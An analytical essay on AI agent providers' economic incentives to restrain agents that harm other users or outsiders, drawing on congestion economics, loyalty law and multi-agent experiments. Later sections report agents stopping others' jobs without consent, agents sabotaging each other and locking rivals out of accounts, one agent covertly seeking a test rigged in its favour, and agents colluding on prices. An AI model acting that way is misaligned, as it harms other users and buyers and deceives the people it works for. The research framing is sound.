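With half of all diners as customers, the provider saves 30 cents by sparing them $15 of harm but loses $1 because the user misses a $10 gain, so it is 70 cents worse off even if it has no rivals. If it served every diner, it would still be 40 cents worse off. At a 50% share, restraint pays only if the harm is more than ten times the gain. The provider would also oppose the common rule, which it would have welcomed at equal rates, because each customer would bring it 60 cents from avoided harm and cost it $1 in missed gains.

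Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people can each have good reason to use an AI agent and still end up worse off together. Their example is job applications, which have become so easy to submit that many firms report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. An applicant whose agent sends 200 applications and lands an extra interview will credit the agent. Applicants whose forms nobody had time to read hear nothing, and they can't trace this to the other 200.

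Shahidi and colleagues expect providers to have trouble telling customers when an agent might fail, and people to have trouble deciding who is to blame when it does. They expect benchmarks and word of mouth to partly make up for this, but these will probably favor agents that win for their own users. OpenAI, for example, measures its agents on tasks such as finding and booking a class (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A test of whether the agent got a place in the class wouldn't show who missed out.

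The rate on losses could even be negative, because harm can increase demand for agents. A job seeker who writes each application by hand and finds that employers no longer answer may conclude that they need an agent too. If every dollar of harm to a provider's customers raised its revenue by 2 cents, a provider with half the market would lose $1.30 each time it held an agent back. Harm to people without an agent would also bring in new customers.

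### How a loss reaches a fund and how it reaches a provider

An investor doesn't face this problem. When the chemical plant's waste costs the brewery money, the fund's shares in the brewery lose value whether or not anybody complains.

| | Diversified fund | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| What it owns | Part of the company that gains and part of the company that loses | No part of any user's gain or loss |
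| How a loss arrives | Its shares fall in value | Customers pay less, leave or sue, its reputation suffers, or its computing costs rise |
| Weight on gains and losses | Equal, if its stakes are equal | Often heavier on gains |
| Effect of acting alone | Competing funds gain just as much | Rivals' users gain more than its own |
| How it changes behavior | Votes and meetings | Its own software |

The provider is more like the firm that manages the fund, which also keeps only a small part of any gain it produces. But that firm's fees rise and fall with its clients' wealth, while a $20 subscription stays the same however well or badly the customer does, until the customer cancels.

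The provider is also in a worse position than the fund manager when it acts alone. A manager's successful campaign benefits competing index funds equally, so no client has a reason to leave. If one provider limits its agents to a single reservation, its rivals' users find more free tables and can still reserve six. The restrained provider's users do worse than its rivals' users, and may leave if they notice.

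Customers can leave an agent much more easily than an index fund can sell a company. *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that only 30% of Muse's new American users were still using the app seven days later. Some of those who left were probably just curious, and they didn't necessarily go to a rival. But if customers come and go this freely, a provider should worry about losing 2.5% of them. Leaving is a poor way to punish harm from other people's agents, though, because a diner who cancels a subscription will still find the restaurants full.

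Meta plans to earn money from Muse differently, by charging businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale. Suppose two Muse users both want the last discounted television in a shop. Meta collects one fee whoever gets it, so it gains nothing from their competition. If a Muse user beats somebody who would have bought the television without Muse, Meta earns a fee it would otherwise have missed. The fee therefore gives Meta no reason to encourage competition between its own users, but a direct reason to help them beat people who don't use Muse.

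The fee also makes businesses Meta's customers, so their losses matter to Meta. A restaurant left with five empty tables can refuse bookings from Muse, and Meta then loses both the fee and something its users want. Meta is working with Walmart, the online shopping company Shopify and others on a standard for dealings between personal agents and businesses. Its finance chief, Susan Li, expects that adoption "will likely be uneven". A large retailer that can refuse to join has far more influence over Meta than a single disappointed diner, so harm to businesses may affect a provider sooner than harm to users.

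A court can make a provider pay for harm to anybody, including people who have never used its agents. In the example with unequal rates, the provider with half of all diners was 70 cents worse off after restraint. Expected damages of about 2.3 cents for each dollar of the $30 harm would make up that difference. But most crowding is lawful. A diner can't sue somebody for reserving too many tables, so liability will mainly discourage tactics such as fraud or breaking into accounts.

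A provider can also suffer bad publicity when its agents harm people who aren't its customers. This effect is probably strongest when one company's agents cause a visible mess, such as buying up every ticket to a concert, and negligible when small losses fall on thousands of people who don't know the cause.

Agents use computing power when they compete with one another, and under a fixed-price subscription the provider pays for it. An agent that checks a booking page every few seconds, or exchanges fifty offers with another agent to settle the price of a bicycle, costs its provider money at every step. If both agents belong to the same provider, it pays for the computing that both use. The provider bears this cost in full, whether or not customers notice any harm.

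Providers do respond to the cost of serving agents. Musk wrote in November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and his company appears to have tightened its weekly usage limit, according to Wright (2026), in *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*. Such a limit reduces wasteful contests between agents, but it also stops users from doing harmless things, so it is weak evidence that a provider would single out harmful tactics.

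The provider's motive for restraint may also weaken as computing gets cheaper. Suppose reserving and canceling the extra tables costs the provider $1.40 in computing. Giving up the tactic saves that money, which turns the 70-cent loss from restraint into a 70-cent gain. Forlini reports that OpenAI puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its newer models, at about one-seventh that of GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. At one-seventh of the cost, the tactic uses only 20 cents of computing, and restraint loses the provider 50 cents. A provider that sells extra computing to heavy users, as Meta intends to, could even profit from the fifty offers.

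### Airlines at congested airports

Economists have studied a similar situation at airports, where adding a flight at 8 a.m. makes every plane behind it wait a little longer. Suppose the flight earns the airline $1,000 but costs the flights behind it $3,000 in delays. The break-even share is again a third, because an airline that operates a third of the delayed flights bears $1,000 of that cost. An airline with half of them bears $1,500 and does better to leave the flight out, while one with a tenth bears $300 and gains by adding it.

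Brueckner (2002) worked out the theory in *Airport congestion when carriers have market power*. An airline alone at an airport takes all the delays into account, so charging it for congestion would serve no purpose. If several airlines share the airport and each plans its flights taking the others' schedules as given, each counts only the delays to its own planes, so a toll should cover the delays it causes to the others. An airline with half the flights would pay half the cost of the delay each of its flights causes, and one of four equal airlines would pay three-quarters. The largest airline would pay the least per flight, which some people consider unfair.

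The same toll would work for restaurants. The five surplus reservations do $30 of harm, or $6 each, so a booking site could charge $6 for each surplus reservation. It could charge a provider with half of all diners only $3 if it trusted that provider to take its own customers' losses into account.

The evidence that airlines behave this way is mixed. Brueckner compared the 25 most congested American airports and found fewer delays where fewer airlines shared the traffic, holding other causes of delay constant. He called this evidence "rudimentary", and 25 airports are a small sample. In 2003, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai also found shorter delays at airports where a few airlines operated more of the flights. But hubs had a larger effect in the other direction, because airlines bunch their flights there so that passengers can change planes quickly, and accept the resulting delays. An airline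 can therefore take full account of the delays it causes itself and still decide that bunching its flights is worthwhile.

Joseph Daniel argued in 1995 that large airlines ignore even the delay they cause their own flights. In his model, a dominant airline shares the airport with many small ones that respond to its schedule. If the dominant airline moves a flight away from 8 a.m., a small competitor takes its place and the line of planes is as long as before. The dominant airline has no reason to move the flight, because it would give up a good departure time without reducing delay. On this view, it should pay a toll for all the delay it causes, including delay to its own flights.

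*Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* derives both conclusions from a single model, so the dispute is largely about how competitors respond. It also shows that Daniel's conclusion is only approximately right when passengers don't see different airlines' flights as perfect substitutes. A small airline then won't replace every flight that the large one moves, so the large one still has some reason to move flights.

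This matters for AI agents because a rival's agent can take a free table within seconds. If rivals' agents take most of the free tables, a provider with half the market is in the position of Daniel's dominant airline. Restraint is more promising where rivals can't easily replace the harm, such as when two of the provider's own agents bid each other up or send each other hundreds of messages.

Airlines also have much better reasons than providers to count the harm to themselves. A late plane costs the airline fuel and wages and causes missed connections, and the airline records the delay to the minute. Economists still disagree about whether airlines respond to such obvious costs, so it would be rash to assume that a provider will respond to losses its customers can't see.

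### Users as the diversified owners

Users of AI agents may resemble a diversified investor more closely than the company that runs the agents does. An index fund investor owns both the polluter and the brewery it harms. Similarly, a person's agent may get them a good restaurant table one Saturday and lose out to other users' agents on another. Users experience both the gain and the harm in full, whether or not either affects the company's revenue.

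If every diner has an agent and all the agents reserve six tables equally often, each diner gains $10 and loses $30 for every time their own agent does it. Diners would still tell their own agent to reserve six tables tonight, but if they could decide how all agents behave, including their own, they would choose one table each and be $20 better off.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, have based a proposal on this second kind of question. They want AI systems to act to some extent for the benefit of people other than the user, even when this is slightly worse for the user, and to do so actively instead of only refusing harmful requests. Because AI companies could use this to impose their own values, the researchers would limit it to uncontroversial behavior. To decide what qualifies, they suggest imagining that all users were asked how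 the systems should behave in every situation, including those where somebody else is the user. Users might well want the systems to steer people gently away from actions that harm others more than they benefit the person acting, in ways that leave everyone better off.

Under this test, an agent could suggest reserving one table instead of six. It couldn't try to expand or restrict access to abortion, since many people would regard either as harmful. The researchers also want companies to publish what they have trained their systems to do, so that outsiders could spot a company serving its own interests. They prefer narrow rules and habits to broad goals, partly because an AI system with a general aim of improving the world might seek power to do it. They would rank these rules and habits below human control and rules against deception or breaking the law.

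Under this model, many users, though not all, would probably agree about the tables. If the harm falls equally on everyone, a ban makes a user who relies on the tactic k times as often as the average give up $10 × k and avoid $30 for each time the average user would have used it. That user gains only if k is below 3. A ticket reseller with k at 10 would lose $70. But fewer than a third of users can exceed three times the average, because otherwise their use alone would add up to more than the total for all users. So more than two-thirds of users would gain or break even, however unevenly they use the tactic.

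That result depends on asking users whether all agents should give up the tactic. If only one provider's agents gave it up, each of its users would avoid only s × $30 instead of the full $30. If the provider served half of all diners, its average user would gain $5, but anyone with k above 1.5 would lose, and they could be more than half of its users. If it served less than a third of diners, even the average user would lose. Muse's users could therefore reasonably vote to let Muse keep reserving six tables while also voting for a law against the practice.

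Users as a group can also want things that harm outsiders. If few users had a car to sell, they would like their agents to join forces to push down the price of secondhand cars. Sellers who don't use the agents would have no say, and neither would restaurants or people who still book by telephone. Forethought's requirement that everyone should benefit would rule out the worst of this only if "everyone" includes people who don't use the agents. As more people use them, the users' interests will move closer to the public's.

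Finding out what users want would also be hard. In a survey, people can support restraint without giving anything up, as they could when Ericson asked them about company profits. A provider that guessed their answers instead would have a financial stake in what it concluded. It could do better by asking users to choose between specific rules, telling them what they would give up under each, and publishing the results.

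A favorable vote still wouldn't make restraint profitable. If everybody else's agent reserves one table, a user who switches to an agent that reserves six gains $10 and suffers none of the $30 harm. Even people who sincerely voted for the limit would be tempted to switch, just as drivers who support a speed limit sometimes break it. The provider could therefore lose customers to a rival even though they had approved the limit.

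## Judging an AI provider's restraint in practice

A provider that wants its agents to do less harm to other people has to know how much harm the agents do now and whether new instructions would reduce it. Researchers have begun to test both, mostly with simulated users.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people who share something scarce. In the first, a single agent acts for the whole group, much as one owner would run both the chemical plant and the brewery. In the second, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message one another. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The table gives the average results for Claude Opus 5.

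| What the users share | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
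| A group order or booking | Orders that respect one user's special request | 88% | 44% |

Every agent in a team apparently ran on the same model, so having a common provider did not by itself lead agents to look after one another's users. Someone has to train or instruct them to show that restraint, and providers will soon have to decide whether to do so. Paliskara and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Dots can already work in a space that a user shares with teammates.

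Greed explains little of the gap. In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. Each researcher tells an agent how much their jobs matter, and the agents have to work out which jobs to drop. Many agents did nothing, and with Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

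Opus 5's agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, yet their teams reached only 30% of the best outcome. Agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models interfered in this way about four to seven times per run, and runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Perhaps the interfering agents were at least deciding which jobs came first. A provider that judged its agents only by how rarely they interfered with one another would therefore miss most of the shortfall.

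### What new instructions changed

The clinic in the experiment is fully booked, so an agent can get an urgent patient seen that day only by moving a routine appointment to another time. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from another caller, and finish the booking before the call ended. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

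That is well above the single agent's 84.3%, but the single agent had not received the new instructions. The result shows that better instructions can close the gap, but not whether separate agents would still do better if the single agent had them too. The instructions also specified whose needs came first. An agent working for a routine patient might reasonably have objected to the move, even though the clinic found that patient another appointment.

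In the computing setting, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

Written rules worked less well for group food orders in which one user asks for something unusual, such as only a side dish. One of the researchers' house rules told agents not to change another user's items until that user's agent had agreed. With the house rules, Opus 5's teams ended up respecting the special request 58% of the time, up from 44%. But an agent still overrode the request at some point in about 73% of runs, the same as before. More than 90% of the overriding changes to other people's items came before the owner's agent had sent any message.

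A check in the ordering software did more, by blocking each order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5's teams had got wrong, 73% came out right with the check and 46% without it. A provider that wants restraint should therefore build it into its software where it can, and test whether agents obey written rules that the software doesn't enforce.

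Paliskara and colleagues designed these scenarios so that the users' requests conflicted only mildly and left room for useful compromises. The results are good evidence that agents waste opportunities to help one another's users, but weaker evidence about cases where one user can win only if another loses.

### Agents that all make the same choice

A provider with millions of users may also cause harm just by running the same model for all of them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down.

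By the last round of one experiment, nine jobs remained. The recovered server could finish six and the other server two. If m agents choose the recovered server and b choose the other, then:

jobs finished = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

In a set of 24 runs, the researchers showed agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 a record of one job succeeding at the recovered server. All nine agents chose that server in every run, so six jobs finished and the other server sat idle. If seven agents had gone to one server and two to the other, eight jobs would have finished, and each user's chance of success would have risen from 67% to 86% at the busier server and to 100% at the quieter one.

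Even a completely selfish agent would have gone to the quieter server if it had foreseen the crowd. The agents failed because they reasoned alike from the same evidence, and agents on all five models in the study left some capacity unused after sharing the news. The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. On OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread across the servers better and finished more jobs than agents that all had the same number.

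The waste can be much larger. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it up to 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Restraint is easiest to justify when no user has to give anything up and the provider saves on computing. Such restraint resembles the cheap emissions cuts that an oil company could make without hurting its own shareholders.

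### Customers who bargain with each other

In other cases, a better result for one customer is a worse result for another. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and then could not intervene. Their agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12.

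If these two effects add up, they almost cancel when both sides have the stronger model, and the price would be only 23 cents higher than if both had the weaker one. A buyer and a seller could each have good reason to pay for an upgrade, yet the two upgrades together would barely change the price, while the provider would collect two larger fees. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each, so an upgrade may do more than shift money between buyer and seller. But they may have taken some of those deals from people with the weaker model.

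The people who did worse didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means a fair deal, participants rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. This supports the earlier concern that a provider will hear little from customers whom other agents have harmed. However, the participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and people might examine the price of a car or a flat more closely.

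### A rule that makes one user worse off

A provider could ban a tactic that helps one customer at another's expense, but the first customer might then lose out. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an invented example in which two people choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one. One of them can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but gives that person more bargaining power.

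Each person does best by choosing the cheap model, whatever the other does, and the second person also does best by adding the tool. The table shows what happens if the platform bans the tool.

| | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowed | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The tool's user gains 0.05 and the other person loses 0.72, about 14 times as much. Under the provider model, a provider that served more than about 7% of the people on the other side of such bargains would profit from a ban on the tool, provided no customers left. The tool's user would still be worse off under the ban.

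How serious this is depends on whether people change sides. Somebody who is in the first position in at least one bargain in fifteen gains from the ban overall. That describes most people who buy and sell now and then. But a landlord who always bargains as a landlord could lose every time.

Compensation would solve the problem in this example. If the platform charged the first person 0.10 and paid it to the second, they would end up with 4.52 and 3.95 respectively, and both would prefer the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that designers of such rules could require that nobody loses. In practice, the provider would have to know who had gained and by how much, which is hard when the losers can't tell.

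A platform can also pay people to cooperate instead of banning anything. Using results from bargaining among 13 models, Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated the effect of giving both sides a discount if both used the models the platform recommended. In their calculation, the total payoff rose by about 30%, and the discounts cost about 10% of the original payoff.

Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11%, but only if the platform excluded one older Gemini model. If that model remained available, the two sides could settle on a worse result than with no limit. Putting everybody on one provider's models therefore doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because the result can depend on which of those models are allowed.

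### Loyalty to the user

A user who loses because of a provider's rule might call the agent disloyal, and the law may come to agree. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose that companies that build or run agents should owe a duty of loyalty to their users, starting in fields such as health care and finance. Within the task that a user had delegated, the company would have to act in that user's best interests. The proposal includes four obligations:

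- The company would disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- It would not steer users toward its own products or partners in ways that seriously hurt them.
- It would use the data it collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more.
- It would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues mainly worry about companies that profit at their users' expense, as when a travel agent books a partner's expensive hotel without mentioning a cheaper one. A rule that protects other users has a better purpose, but a duty of loyalty might still forbid it. They point out that a lawyer who uses one client's information to benefit another breaches the duty even if the first client loses nothing. Fund managers face a similar limit.

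The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would bar behavior that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". A provider has a financial reason to adopt a rule restraining its agents only if the rule benefits it, but if even one user loses as a result, the provider may be doing what the bill prohibits. A provider that lost money on the rule would be easier to defend, but it would also be much less likely to adopt the rule.

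The best solution is to tell users in advance what the agent will and won't do for them. A client who hires a lawyer knowing that the lawyer won't lie for them can't reasonably complain when the lawyer refuses. Similarly, a provider could offer an agent that reserves only one table at a time and tell users about this limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that disclosure often fails, because people need time to read it and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Users also can't see the options an agent passed up, so the provider should mention the rule again whenever it changes the result. For instance, it could tell the user that a second table was available but that the agent reserves only one at a time.

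Agents can trade away a user's interests even when no rule tells them to. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon began sabotaging one another, sometimes by locking the others out of their accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, one of the stronger models, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

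In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. All three users would probably have been glad the sabotage stopped, but none had agreed to let a contest decide. One agent also privately looked for a test that would seem neutral while favoring its own version. A loyal agent would have stopped and asked its user, as agents did in many of the other truces.

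Some people will avoid a provider's rule by running an agent themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose designers built in no safety limits. Such agents can take whatever the provider's agents leave free.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two companies' published rules allow for restraint in different ways. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society", and to avoid unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, Claude serves Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude is supposed to weigh helpfulness to all three against other values.

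Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation but not represent that side's interests. When buying a car, for example, Claude could refuse to invent a competing offer, but it shouldn't agree to a higher price just because the seller needs the money.

OpenAI gives its models less freedom to judge what is good for society. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue that goal on their own. They follow a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users. OpenAI argues that it would otherwise be settling moral questions for everybody.

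OpenAI could still write a specific limit into its rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains some rules that users cannot change and some defaults that users or developers can override. Suppose the limit is one restaurant reservation, and a tenth of users make 60% of the surplus reservations. If the limit were a default and those users all switched it off, it would prevent at most 40% of the harm. A fixed rule would stop them too, but it would also bind someone with a good reason to hold two tables, such as a person planning a dinner for a guest who may need a wheelchair.

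Anthropic's approach could handle that exception better, since Claude can take the reason into account. But it also makes it harder for users to predict what Claude will do and for outsiders to check whether it treats people consistently. For an everyday limit that applies to millions of similar requests, a narrow rule with a few stated exceptions is probably better.

### How restraint can become price-fixing

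A provider could create a cartel by accident if it told every agent to avoid any step that costs the provider's other users more than the agent's own user gains. This rule would stop agents from reserving six tables. But suppose two airlines on the same route both let the provider's agents set their fares. In the airline example, the fare cut cost one airline twice what it earned the other. The rule would block that cut unless more than 80% of the passengers' gain went to people who also used the provider. The airlines would not have to speak to each other, because the same provider's agents would be setting both fares.

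Agents may not need such a rule to collude. Anthropic ran a game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

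The private agreements are better evidence than the matching prices. Sellers of the same product may also charge the same price when they compete hard, so matching prices alone don't prove that buyers paid too much. But the experiment suggests that a provider can't assume its agents will compete just because each is trying to make a profit for its own user.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They argued that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that its recommendations helped them keep rents up. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, which contained no finding that RealPage had broken the law. Under the settlement, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its software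 only on private data at least a year old.

A settlement with one company doesn't establish the law for others, but an AI provider could learn a lot from these terms. The provider may know far more than RealPage did, including the lowest price each seller would accept. The data rule that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would help here as well as with loyalty. It would let a provider use what a landlord's agent learns only to carry out that landlord's instructions, not to advise a competing landlord.

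Buyers can form a cartel too. Suppose two users want the same secondhand car. It is worth $9,000 to one and $8,500 to the other, and the seller would accept $7,000. If their agents bid against each other, the price rises to about $8,500. If the provider tells its agents not to compete, the first user might pay only $7,000, saving $1,500 at the seller's expense.

If the same provider instead told each agent to send the seller one message rather than a hundred, it would save the seller time without affecting the price. The safest policy is not to apply any rule about restraint to the prices agents ask or offer, or to how much competing sellers produce. Agents should compete on those as hard as the law allows, even when this hurts another of the provider's users.

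### Checking a proposed rule

Suppose a provider finds that its agents book several driving tests for each learner and later cancel all but one. Other learners wait longer, and some canceled places go unused. The provider considers limiting each learner to one booking at a time, but it should have to pass five checks before adopting the limit.

1. Show the harm. The provider could apply the limit in some towns but not in others, and compare how long all learners wait. Comparing users within the same town would be misleading, because those under the limit would give up their spare bookings while everybody in the line got the benefit. A trial by town would also reveal whether rivals' agents simply take the places that become free.

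2. Tell the users. Learners should know before they hand over the task that the agent will hold only one test date. A promise that the agent "acts responsibly" would tell them nothing. The provider should also disclose what it gains from the limit, such as lower computing costs.

3. Make sure that no group of users pays for the rest. A nurse whose shifts change every week may need a spare date more than a student does. If the trial shows that people like this end up waiting longer, the provider could allow them a second booking. A shorter average wait would not be enough to justify the limit.

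4. Protect buyers, sellers and people who don't use the agents. Learners who book by telephone should wait no longer than before. The limit should also leave prices alone, so that driving schools can still undercut one another even if they all use the same provider. And the provider shouldn't use one learner's private information to help another.

5. Let outsiders check. The provider should publish the rule and the results of the trial, and let independent researchers send its agents test requests. The food orders showed how often agents break a rule that they have in writing. If the limit doesn't shorten waiting times, the provider should drop it. If it does, the provider should ask the agency that runs the tests to set the same limit for everybody, including learners whose agents come from a rival.
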